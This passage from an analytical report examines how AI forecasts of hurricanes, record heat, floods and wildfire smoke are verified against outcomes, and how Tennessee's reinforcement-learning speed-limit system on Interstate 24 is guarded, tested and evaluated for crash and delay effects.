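The participants who answered law school questions with the AI's explanations accepted 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. At an AI accuracy of 60%, these rates give an overall accuracy of 72.5%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have reached only 87%, less than the AI alone. At these rates, people improve on the AI only when its accuracy is below about 81%.

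People would probably behave differently. As a system improves, they are likely to accept more of its correct answers and more of its errors. The students who gave up a correct answer 67% of the time did so after seeing the chatbot succeed only four times, whereas a dispatcher or flood forecaster might see hundreds of successes between failures. Professionals also know more than students, can ask a colleague, and answer for the outcome, all of which could help them catch an error. The catch rates from short experiments are therefore poor estimates of the rates on a real shift. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful. An agency can reasonably expect operators to judge a system better if they learn how its predictions turned out, though it cannot say how much better.

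The Copenhagen trial took place during ordinary shifts, but four in five alerts were false, so dispatchers could not get used to a system that was almost always right.

Measuring rare errors directly would take a long time. If a system makes one error in 200 recommendations and an operator handles 20 per shift, an error occurs about once every ten shifts, and collecting 50 errors takes about 500 shifts. If operators caught half of those errors, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. An agency could learn faster and more safely by running long simulated shifts on past data and planting a wrong prediction in a few of them, without telling operators which ones. It should use errors its own model has made, because a prediction that someone has reversed may be too easy to catch.

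## Verification records: AI forecasts of storms, floods and fires compared with what happened

Forecasting agencies store each forecast when they issue it and later compare it with what happened. The most thorough public records of this kind come from the US National Hurricane Center, which scores AI models, physical simulations and its own human forecasters by the same rules.

### How the Center scores a forecast

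Every six hours during a storm, a forecaster at the Center issues an official forecast of the storm's position and maximum wind at eight lead times, from 12 hours to five days. If something unexpected happens and the forecaster issues a special advisory, the Center still scores the original forecast (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*), so a quick correction does not improve the score.

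Storm forecasts are checked against the "best track", a smoothed history of the storm that analysts draw up afterwards. The smoothing can put the track five to ten miles from where the eye was at a particular hour. The British Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* instead uses the positions that warning centres reported in real time, and notes that switching to the best track usually changes the seasonal averages only slightly.

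Track error is the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, and intensity error is the difference between its forecast and actual maximum wind. The Center compares both with the errors of a baseline forecast based only on how past storms behaved and what the current storm is doing. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official two-day forecasts had an average track error of 53.4 nautical miles (99 km), compared with 190.6 for the baseline. Their skill, the percentage by which their error was smaller than the baseline's, was 72%.

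When the Center compares models, it uses only the forecast times that all of them covered, since a model that skipped a difficult storm would otherwise look better. It also counts only model results that a forecaster could have seen before issuing the official forecast. The main US physics model finishes its noon run about an hour after the official forecast goes out, so the Center uses an earlier run and shifts it to match the storm's latest position and strength.

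The Center scores a forecast only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time it was for. The averages therefore leave out forecasts that a storm would continue when it had already ended, which makes the models look more accurate than they would if those errors counted.

### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

The Center first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025. The most successful was Google DeepMind's, which was trained on global weather data and nearly 5,000 past storms. It made 50 predictions at a time that season, and the Center scored their average. The table gives average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles. The consensus is a weighted average of several models' forecasts, corrected for their past biases.

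| Lead time | Official forecast (human) | DeepMind (AI) | Consensus | European physics model | US physics model | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 170 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 135 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 103 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 78 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 59 |

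In the Atlantic, the AI model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead, so Cangialosi and colleagues seem too modest when they write that it "slightly outperformed" the official forecast over that range. The advantage was gone by day five. In the eastern Pacific, the two were level at one day, but the AI model's errors were 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. Chance probably explains part of both patterns, because the Atlantic comparison covers at most 11 named storms and forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to share the same error.

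The AI model's forecasts of storm strength were less impressive. In the Atlantic, its three-day forecasts of maximum wind were off by an average of 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecast and about half the baseline's 31.0. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate at every lead time.

The table compares the AI model with forecasters who could see its output, among other sources, before they issued their own forecasts. Their Atlantic track forecasts for the first three days would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's, though they could not have known that when the season began.

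Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's account of its August 2026 paper in *Nature*, reports a larger gain. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as other models' two-day forecasts. The Center's 2025 figures show a similar gain over the European model, the best single physics model in the table. DeepMind's track error was 66.5 miles at three days, and the European model's was 65.2 miles at two days. The gain was about half a day over the consensus, which forecasters already had and which had an error of 66.3 miles at two and a half days.

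Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote both the Center's report and the *Nature* paper. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who supplied the preliminary figures for 2026, also co-wrote the paper. The scoring rules leave little room for favouritism, but the report, the paper and the 2026 figures are not three independent assessments.

According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Franklin's figures to 6 September show that DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than all other public models in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific. It also beat the official track forecast. The Center published its report on the 2025 season in March 2026, so its verified results for this season are probably some months away.

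### What forecasters do with the model

Forecasters at the Center compare several models and often start from a consensus, or average, of their forecasts. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 40 miles too far east, the average is 10 miles off. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) tested adding four earlier AI models to the consensus for storms in 2023. This cut the consensus track error by up to 11% at longer lead times. The AI models forecast intensity less accurately than the simple baseline did, but adding them did not make the intensity consensus worse.

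From 2023 to 2025, the official track forecasts, which human forecasters make, also changed less from one update to the next than those of the main physics models and the consensus aids. This steadiness, which average error does not measure, makes it easier for an emergency manager to commit to a plan.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was a hard test because the models disagreed widely. According to slides from NOAA, the Center's parent agency, the official forecast four days before landfall put a major hurricane over western Jamaica and was off by only 11 nautical miles. DeepMind's model did about as well as the official forecasts or slightly better. The US physics model kept predicting that the storm would turn out to sea, and a hurricane specialist quoted by Gizmodo put its average five-day error at over 500 miles. A forecaster who trusted it would have had little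 reason to warn Jamaica. The verification record contains only positions and winds, so it does not show how many people moved in time, or whether they would have moved without the AI.

Forecast errors are most dangerous for the storms that strengthen fastest. The Center defines rapid intensification as an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, and the Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025. They are the main reason the official two-day intensity error was 13.7 knots, against a target of 10. From 2023 to 2025, human forecasters detected more of these episodes than the models they were compared with.

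The eastern Pacific comparison omits the season's first five storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available to the Center. The fifth storm, Erick, intensified rapidly before hitting southern Mexico, and the official forecast badly underestimated it. The season's averages therefore don't show whether the AI model would have predicted that intensification.

Other AI models are known to be poor at forecasting storm intensity. In 2025 the European Centre's (ECMWF's) AI model beat its physics model on track but had essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) used the AI model's past intensity errors to train a second AI model to predict new errors and subtract them. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports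 that the corrected forecasts were about as good as the best available when tested on 2025 storms excluded from the training.

The range of predictions can also be wrong even when the average is good. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, scored whole sets of predictions for the 2025 storms. A DeepMind model gave better location probabilities than the European physics ensemble in 90% of storms, but the AI models still had problems with intensity and with the spread of their predictions. DeepMind's next model had smaller average errors but a narrower spread, which *WeatherNext 3* (2026) suggests may come from overfitting. DeepMind now runs 1,000 predictions per storm instead of 50, which gives finer estimates of small probabilities but does not help if the predictions are too alike.

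The Center uses its record to show the public how wrong a forecast may be. It draws the cone on hurricane maps from circles wide enough to contain two-thirds of its track errors over the previous five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the three-day circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles, down from 100. One storm centre in three should fall outside its circle. The radius is the same for a storm that is easy to forecast as for one like Melissa.

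### Record heat, cold and wind

Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models like DeepMind's have no physics built in and find patterns in historical records. Such models may therefore struggle to forecast weather with no precedent. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in *Science Advances*.

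The study divided the world's land into a grid and found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the AI models were trained. It then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, although one heatwave can account for many neighbouring cases. The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the European Centre's high-resolution physics model, HRES.

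The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models consistently forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm, and they predicted too few records of every kind. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a value broke the old record. HRES showed only a mild version of this for heat and wind.

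Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to interpolation. An AI model learns to interpolate between past weather patterns, so its forecasts behave as if they had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. The equations in a physics model have no such ceiling.

A second explanation, which would apply even in familiar weather, is that these AI models each give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is 37.8°C. If the temperature reaches 42°C, that forecast is 4.2 degrees too low, even though it reflects the odds exactly. A physics model run once gives one possible outcome instead of the average, so it will sometimes forecast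 42°C.

Looking only at days when a record fell also favours a model that forecasts too many, because nobody counts its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew this and ran other tests that did count them, in which HRES still came out ahead. But Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, with the same Zhang among the authors, found that the ranking depends heavily on the score. They compared HRES with three AI models on the weather of 2022. For record heat, over lead times of one to ten days, the results were:

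| Model | Records missed | Alarms that were false | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 37 |

Under the cost–loss rule, the better model depends on how much the user spends to act and how much loss that prevents. For every 100 heat records, HRES catches 26 more than Aurora but raises 114 more alarms in total. Acting on HRES is therefore worthwhile if 114 extra actions cost less than the 26 extra losses they prevent, so each action must cost less than about 23% of the avoidable loss. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply should prefer HRES, the physics model, while a factory that would have to shut down might prefer Aurora. The contrast is sharper for wind records, of which Aurora missed 90% and HRES 62%.

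### Many forecasts instead of one

An agency can use an ensemble, which gives a probability of breaking the record, instead of relying on an average or a single run. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have much the same trouble with records, because the ensembles learn from the same history. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that this expectation was too pessimistic, at least for temperature.

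*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics ensemble on the heat of 2022. For forecasts of record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every run of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. Even 12 hours ahead, every run of the physics ensemble was too cool for London during the July heatwave.

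A standard statistical correction based on the physics ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019 fixed part of its problem, leaving only 9% to 16% of records above its range. The AI ensembles still had better Brier scores, but an agency that already corrects its physics forecasts would gain less by switching to AI than the raw figures imply.

The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Weather services usually check global forecasts against an analysis, a gridded estimate of the weather that combines measurements with a model. Wessel and colleagues used two analyses, one with about 623,000 cases of record heat in 2022 and the other with about 796,000. Only 317,000 cases appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly did better when checked against one analysis, but the results were mixed with the other. The AI ensembles also did better when checked against thermometers at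 5,778 weather stations, though performance was much lower. Half of the station records were above every AI prediction, and 62% to 63% were above every physics prediction. Some of these misses are to be expected because a station measures the heat in one place while a forecast covers a whole grid cell, but they still matter because people also experience the heat in one place.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles against a physics ensemble. All four were better at forecasting whether heat or cold would pass the old record, but the results for wind were mixed. For DeepMind's model, about 99% of the improvement in two-day heat forecasts came from giving fewer false alarms on days when no record fell. When a record did fall, its predictions were on average 3% worse than those of the physics ensemble. Only 28 cases of heat were more than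 two standard deviations beyond the old record, and some of those were neighbouring cases in the same heatwave.

The *Science Advances* result is therefore a good reason not to wait for a single AI forecast to cross a record threshold, but it is weaker evidence that AI cannot predict a record. An agency could reasonably use an AI ensemble for heat and act at a probability that suits its costs, but it has good reason to run a physics model as well for extreme wind. Most of the evidence for the ensembles comes from one year.

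### Rivers without gauges

Verifying a river forecast requires a gauge, and many rivers that flood have none. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) trained Google's AI river model without data from certain gauges, then tested it at those gauges. Across 5,680 of them, its forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from the Global Flood Awareness System, a European system built on a physical simulation. Reliability here combines the share of floods predicted with the share of alarms that were correct.

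The test did not require the model to get the water level right. The researchers counted a hit if the model's flow and the measured flow each passed their own threshold, such as the flow exceeded once in five years, within two days of each other. A model that always runs a metre too low can pass, because its threshold is also a metre too low. Using separate thresholds is sensible for deciding whether an unusual flood is coming, but the duty officer in the river town needs to know whether the water will reach 3.0 m, which requires tying the forecast to a local measurement.

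A model may also do worse on a river that nobody has ever measured than on one with a hidden gauge, because countries with many gauges tend to have better rainfall data. And a 30-year gauge record will contain about six floods of the size that comes once in five years, but more likely than not none of the size that comes once in 50.

### Smoke that a person confirms

People can quickly check whether AI has detected a real wildfire by looking at the camera image. California's state fire agency began using AI in 2023 to search for smoke in images from ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,000 cameras run by UC San Diego. When the AI flags an image, staff at a command centre check it before they send a crew. *TIME* reported that in the first two months the system identified 77 fires before anyone had called the emergency number.

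A count of the fires an AI detected early is little evidence of its accuracy without the false alarms and misses. Suppose the AI flags 200 images in a month, staff confirm 50 fires, and callers report another 30 that the AI did not flag. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were real fires, is 25%, which may be acceptable if each check takes half a minute. The hit rate, the share of fires that the AI flagged, is 50 out of 80, or 63%. Staff cannot raise the hit rate by checking alerts, because checking only removes false alarms.

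Operators can also be wrong when they check alerts. If a tired operator dismisses real smoke as dust, the log will show a false alarm, and an AI trained on that log will become less likely to flag similar smoke. An agency can find these cases by matching rejected alerts with fires that callers later reported at the same place. It should also record when the AI raised each alert and when a person confirmed it, because a 20-minute delay before someone looks at the screen removes most of the benefit of early detection.

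## Field deployments: automated traffic control with checks and overrides

A traffic control system can act and check the result thousands of times a day, while agencies learn slowly from floods and fires because these are rare. Since 8 March 2024, an AI system has set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, a road that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Electronic signs hang from 67 gantries, about half a mile apart in each direction, and the system updates them every 30 seconds. A limit of 30 mph is in effect a prediction that a driver will meet slow traffic before the next sign. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, call the system the first field deployment in which a group of AI controllers learned to set speed limits together.

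The controllers learned by trial and error in a traffic simulator. Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, scored them on posting low limits in congestion, lowering limits smoothly ahead of a queue, and keeping limits high when traffic allowed. They trained eight controllers on a seven-mile stretch, then tested 34 on 17 miles. This worked because every controller follows the same learned rules, called a policy, and needs data only from its own part of the road. Castro and Barbour (2025) report in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, the state transport department's own evaluation, that the original plan was to use data from the real signs and sensors, but construction ran late. They advise other agencies to wait for validated sensor data before training a model.

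### One 30-second cycle

Radar units about every 0.3 miles measure the traffic in each lane. The system receives speeds averaged over the last 90 seconds, which reduces noise but makes a sudden stop show up late. A program estimates any missing readings from the others.

The policy then sets the speed limit for one gantry at a time, starting at the far end of the road and moving back towards the oncoming drivers. For each gantry it receives five numbers: the speed of the traffic there, the share of time that vehicles occupy the sensor's detection zone, the same two measurements for the next gantry back, and the limit it has just chosen for the next gantry ahead. It can choose a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

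US rules allow a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring signs in a slowdown. A step called masking therefore removes every speed limit option more than 10 mph above the limit at the next gantry ahead. If that gantry shows 30, only 30 and 40 remain. Drivers approaching a queue see 60, 50, 40 and then 30.

Three safety guards can still change the result:

| Guard | The policy proposes | The guard changes it to |
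|---|---|---|
| Speed-matching | 30 mph where traffic is moving at 43 mph and the next sign shows 50 | 50 mph |
| Maximum limit | 70 mph where the legal maximum is 55 | 55 mph |
| Debounce | 30, 60 and 50 mph at three gantries in a row | 30, 50 and 50 mph |

The speed-matching guard acts when the policy picks a limit of 30 mph, or 70 mph on a crowded road. It rounds the actual traffic speed up to the next multiple of ten and posts that limit, provided the drop to the next sign stays within 10 mph. If a sign would show a higher limit than both its neighbours, which would encourage drivers to speed up and then brake, the debounce guard lowers it to the higher of the two neighbouring limits.

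Finally, the control centre's own software checks that the full set of limits breaks no rule, then posts it. The check is useful because one guard's correction could break a rule that an earlier step had enforced. Nobody approves individual limits, since the system makes about 193,000 decisions a day, more than two a second, and a person could not keep up. Operators instead watch the road and can set a lower maximum for roadworks or other special events.

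Unlike runtime assurance, the guards do not predict what will happen next. They can stop a speed limit that is illegal or confusing, but not a legal one that is wrong for the traffic. If the radar misses a queue, a limit of 70 mph passes every guard, because the speed-matching guard uses the same radar.

### Testing on live traffic

In an open-loop test from 1 January to 8 March 2024, the policy chose limits from live data while an older program with fixed rules controlled the signs. The engineers compared the policy's limits with the traffic, adjusted the masking and guards, and repeated the test until they were satisfied.

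An open-loop test puts no driver at risk, and it includes real crashes and faulty sensors that a simulator might leave out. But because drivers never see the speed limits the system chooses, the test cannot reveal a harmful feedback loop, in which a low limit slows traffic and the slower traffic leads the system to set another low limit.

After the launch, the team reversed the arrangement, so that the learned policy controlled the signs while the old rules ran in the background. This let the researchers compare both on the same traffic. The comparison is fairer than one between different months, but the traffic had already responded to the policy's limits, not to those the old rules would have set.

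Every new version of the software goes through about a month of testing on live data at Vanderbilt University, which developed the policy. Staff then connect it to the control centre's software and work through a checklist of expected responses before it can control the signs. A mirror of the working system runs at Vanderbilt so engineers can spot and fix disruptions quickly. The team had put 16 releases through this process by December 2024. Castro and Barbour write that the system now learns from real traffic, but Zhang and colleagues describe corrections that engineers make through new releases.

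### How often the guards stepped in

The most widely quoted result is that the policy acted without correction 98% of the time. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* calls this "98% effectiveness". The figure covers 34 million decisions over six months but excludes six gantries in each direction where the maximum speed limit is below 70 mph.

| Share of decisions that no guard changed | All gantries | Without special-limit gantries |
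|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Leaving those gantries out is reasonable when judging the policy, because the engineers trained it as if every gantry had a maximum of 70 mph. On an empty road, it keeps proposing 70 where the law allows 55, and the guard has to correct it. The peak-hour figures are more informative, because for much of the day the correct limit is the maximum. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed 13.5% of decisions even excluding the special-limit gantries, mostly because the proposed limit was too far from the actual speed of traffic.

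The 98% figure also includes decisions in which masking had already removed the policy's first choice. It measures how often the policy stayed within the limits, not how often those limits were right.

### How often the warnings were right

The researchers checked the speed limits against an independent record from 276 high-resolution cameras, which track individual vehicles on about four miles of the road. They calculated the speeds that drivers would have met on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 and compared them with the limits on seven westbound gantries.

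A warning counted as correct if a driver who was about to slow below 30 mph had just passed a sign that showed 30. It counted as false if the sign showed 30 but the driver never slowed below 40 mph before the next gantry.

| Program | Its input data | Checked against | Slow traffic correctly warned of | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy (AI) | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
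| Old rules | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy (AI) | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy (AI) | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The AI missed 11.4% of the slowdowns and the old rules missed 25.6%, with almost the same share of false warnings. This is the best evidence that learning improved the system, because both programs had the same data on the same mornings. The definition of a miss is strict, since it includes cases where a driver saw 40 mph posted before slowing to 25.

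The third row shows a risk that other agencies also face if they check a system against its own sensors. When the researchers checked this system against its own radar, it seemed to miss only 2% of slowdowns. But the radar averages out short stops, so the policy doesn't warn of them and the radar record doesn't show that it missed them. More detailed input would have prevented about half the misses, as the last row shows.

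False warnings were rare partly because the researchers tested the policy during the morning rush, when this stretch is often congested. At midday, when slow traffic is much less common, a larger share of the warnings could be false.

### How quickly the system responded

The researchers identified 546 unexpected slowdowns, such as those after a crash, in radar records from January to June 2024. On average, the learned policy lowered a speed limit less than one minute after the slowdown began. The old rules took 2.15 minutes. For the 337 slowdowns that also appeared in the control centre's database, the centre reported them more than nine minutes after they began.

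This comparison slightly favours the AI. Timing starts when slow traffic becomes visible on the radar, not when the vehicles collide. The policy also only has to lower a number on a sign, whereas a report from the control centre means someone knows something about what happened.

Staff soon began using the speed signs to detect incidents. One operator told Castro and Barbour that low limits at an unusual time or place often reveal a crash before the police receive a call. Another set the screen to show only signs that had changed. Staff then check a nearby camera to find out what is wrong.

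Even so, the nine-minute head start helps the ambulance only if somebody notices the sign. In the first year of the signs, the centre's own detection time fell by only 7%, and the share of crashes it logged rose by 7%. Most of that year came before the learned policy was introduced, so the gain may be larger now.

This informal use avoids the frequent false alarms of automatic incident detection, in which a program raises an alarm when traffic readings look like a crash. A program that checked every radar unit on this road, in both directions, every 30 seconds would make about 346,000 checks a day. With one false alarm in 10,000 checks, it would raise about 35 false alarms a day, against about three real slowdowns, so 8% of its alarms would be correct. An operator who had to check a camera after each alarm would have good reason to switch the program off.

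Requiring several suspicious readings in a row would reduce false alarms, but each extra reading adds 30 seconds to the delay. The speed signs can react sooner because slow traffic justifies a lower limit with or without a crash. Castro and Barbour report that the activation threshold fell from three minutes to 30 seconds.

### Did crashes fall?

Zhang and colleagues report that the system reduced the crash rate by 26%. They compared the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after, and separated crashes by whether the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit. For the earlier year, they ran old radar data through the program to find when it would have reduced the limit. The last row adds up their figures.

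| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign showing a reduced limit, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Sign showing the maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| All | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% appears to be the 14% fall plus the 12% rise, on the assumption that crashes would have risen by 12% everywhere without the signs. Total crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The US Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) puts the 14% fall in its headline and does not mention the 12% rise.

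A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the signs from that of other changes. Drivers, weather and roadworks differ from year to year, and the state began using lane-closure signs on the same gantries at the same time. The road also had one of the highest crash rates in Tennessee, and a road that has had unusually bad years tends to improve somewhat by chance. The crash counts are also small. They work out to about 221 under reduced limits in the first year and 190 in the second, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

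The split between the first two rows is also uncertain. If the old radar data made the program "reduce" limits more often than new data would have, some crashes would move from the second row to the first, but only in the earlier year. The first row would then fall and the second would rise even if the signs had no effect. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, considered the older radar data too limited to represent traffic before the signs, and used speeds from another source to compare travel times.

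The comparison also doesn't test the AI itself, because the old rules controlled the signs for more than 70% of the "after" year. Castro and Barbour also looked at the learned policy's first ten months separately and found 16% fewer crashes than the average for the same months of 2021 and 2022, and 23% fewer rear-end crashes. But crashes had already fallen by 18% in the summer of 2023, when the signs had just gone live, and by only 1% in the following autumn and winter. Swings this large make it hard to attribute any particular share of the reduction to the policy.

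Missing records add to the doubt. Over about five months, the control centre's database contained only 56% of the crashes that the cameras detected, and the police-based database contained 45%. If a new system helps staff notice more crashes, the recorded number can rise even when fewer crashes happen.

### A comparison with other roads

Nearby motorways without the signs give a better idea of what would have happened on Interstate 24 without them. Over the same period, crashes rose by about 19% on one of these motorways and 9% on another, so an unchanged total on Interstate 24 looks fairly good.

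Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, used nearby roads to predict how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the signs. They covered the two years before the signs and the two years after, and the learned policy was in control for roughly two-thirds of the later period. They expected 1,314 rear-end crashes and counted 1,130, or 14% fewer. Crashes with minor injuries fell by 10%. The rear-end result is more convincing than the 26% because rear-end crashes are the type that queue warnings should prevent.

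Their result for serious injuries is unclear. The text gives an 18% reduction, but the table lists 34 crashes compared with the 29 the model predicted, which would be an increase. Castro and Barbour also found slightly more serious-injury crashes under the learned policy, 30 compared with 27.

The two evaluations disagree most about secondary crashes, which happen in the queue behind an earlier crash. Castro and Barbour repeat the Vanderbilt team's finding that these crashes halved, from 7.2 a month to 3.6. Gu and Han identified them by a different method and counted 97 in the year before the signs and 78 in the year after, a fall of 20%. Their yearly count had already dropped from 158 to 97 over the previous two years, so part of the later fall may continue that decline.

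The extra safety seems to have come with longer trips. Gu and Han found that the typical peak-hour delay per mile rose by about 9% eastbound and 41% westbound. Congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. They think this is probably because the signs react early and cautiously. Growing traffic explains some of the delay, especially westbound. Before the signs, the average westbound trip had been getting about three minutes longer every year. It lengthened by 2.8 minutes in the first year with them, then shortened by about one minute.

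These choices strongly affect whether the project looks worthwhile. Castro and Barbour's evaluation for the state estimates benefits of $4.98 for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han estimate $1.13. The state's evaluation assumes a longer life for the equipment and a lower discount rate. It also credits the project with preventing one fatal crash a year, worth $13.2 million, or 44% of its yearly crash savings. Fatal crashes fell from nine a year to eight, which could easily be chance, and Gu and Han left fatal crashes out of their estimate.

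Similar signs have also reduced crashes without a learned policy. The Virginia Transportation Research Council's *Operational and Safety Effects of the I–95 Variable Speed Limit System* (2025) describes an automated variable speed limit that Virginia has run on Interstate 95 since June 2022. The rate of fatal and injury crashes fell by 22% and the rate of rear-end crashes by 9%, according to the US Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026). *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes and 20% fewer rear-end crashes. An agency that already has such signs should therefore not expect a similar fall from adding AI. Its likely gain is fewer missed warnings, which is the improvement that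 the cameras measured.

### Simulating a response before choosing it

Some traffic centres manage a motorway and the surrounding roads together, which engineers call integrated corridor management. After a crash, a centre might divert drivers to a parallel road and lengthen the green lights there. Many decision support systems simulate traffic under several possible responses and recommend the best one. They predict traffic with a physical model of vehicle movements, not with AI.

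Simulation lets staff compare plans before any driver has to follow one, but it takes minutes, while the Tennessee system responds in seconds. If 6,000 vehicles an hour arrive at a crash and only 3,600 can pass, the queue grows by 40 vehicles a minute, or 200 during a five-minute simulation. A centre can reduce the delay by preparing plans for common crash sites in advance, as long as it checks that the traffic still resembles what the plan assumed. Castro and Barbour add that detailed simulations are expensive to build and need constant updating as roads change.

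There is little evidence of the benefits. The Tennessee Department of Transportation (2023) cited an analysis which found that corridor management in San Diego can save commuters more than 1,400 person-hours a day, but this is what the system can do, not what drivers experienced. Castro and Barbour write that researchers have formally evaluated very few such projects in almost 50 years, and mostly examined the software rather than the people using it.

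In an early project on Long Island, New York, the system diverted motorway drivers to a parallel road with spare capacity, but that road filled up and drivers returned to the motorway. These swings were so severe that the engineers had to correct them before the evaluation could continue. Such swings can repeat in less than two minutes, so an operator may receive one recommendation and then its opposite. The usual remedy is to keep a plan in place for a minimum time and change it only for a clear improvement, although this also makes the system slower to abandon a bad plan.

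Tennessee also plans to use its AI system for diversions. The system will propose new signal timings and email the towns along the parallel road, which must confirm the timings before they take effect. The motorway operators' role is closer to overriding the system. Construction delays kept the diversion part out of the evaluation, and the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* page describes the parallel road's system as still awaiting launch.

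Castro and Barbour conclude that operators rarely change or ignore the system's suggestions. They base this on interviews rather than a count of decisions, and only one of the four published interviews includes questions about the suggestions. The operator in that interview gave the suggestions the top rating. But operators who over-rely on a system would also rarely change its suggestions, so an agency needs to record which suggestions later proved wrong and how operators responded to them.

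### When the detectors fail

Traffic signals can also adapt to live data by giving more green time to the road where detectors count more vehicles. Such a signal needs a fallback for broken detectors, and the simplest is a fixed plan for each time of day. If a detector on a quiet side street sticks on "vehicle waiting", the signal would keep giving green time to an empty street while the main road backed up. When the reading has not changed for, say, ten minutes, the controller can ignore the detector and switch to the fixed plan.

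The fixed plan performs worse than a working adaptive one, but it does not depend on the detector. A plan based on traffic from five years ago may no longer fit, however. The city also has to tell somebody when the signal switches to the fixed plan. Otherwise the detector can stay broken for months, because the signal still appears to work.

Tennessee's Interstate 24 system fills small gaps in its data with estimates, which is reasonable if one radar unit fails and its neighbours still work, but riskier if several fail together. *Calibrating Adaptive Smoothing Methods for Freeway Traffic Reconstruction* (2026) applied settings from Interstate 24 to data from Virginia's Interstate 95, which uses the same type of radar, and found more frequent and irregular gaps. Nobody could check the accuracy of the estimates for Interstate 95 because it had no independent record of traffic. An agency that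 copies the Tennessee system would need to decide how many missing sensors are too many and what the signs should show when that happens.

### Why fast reaction works, and where it is too late

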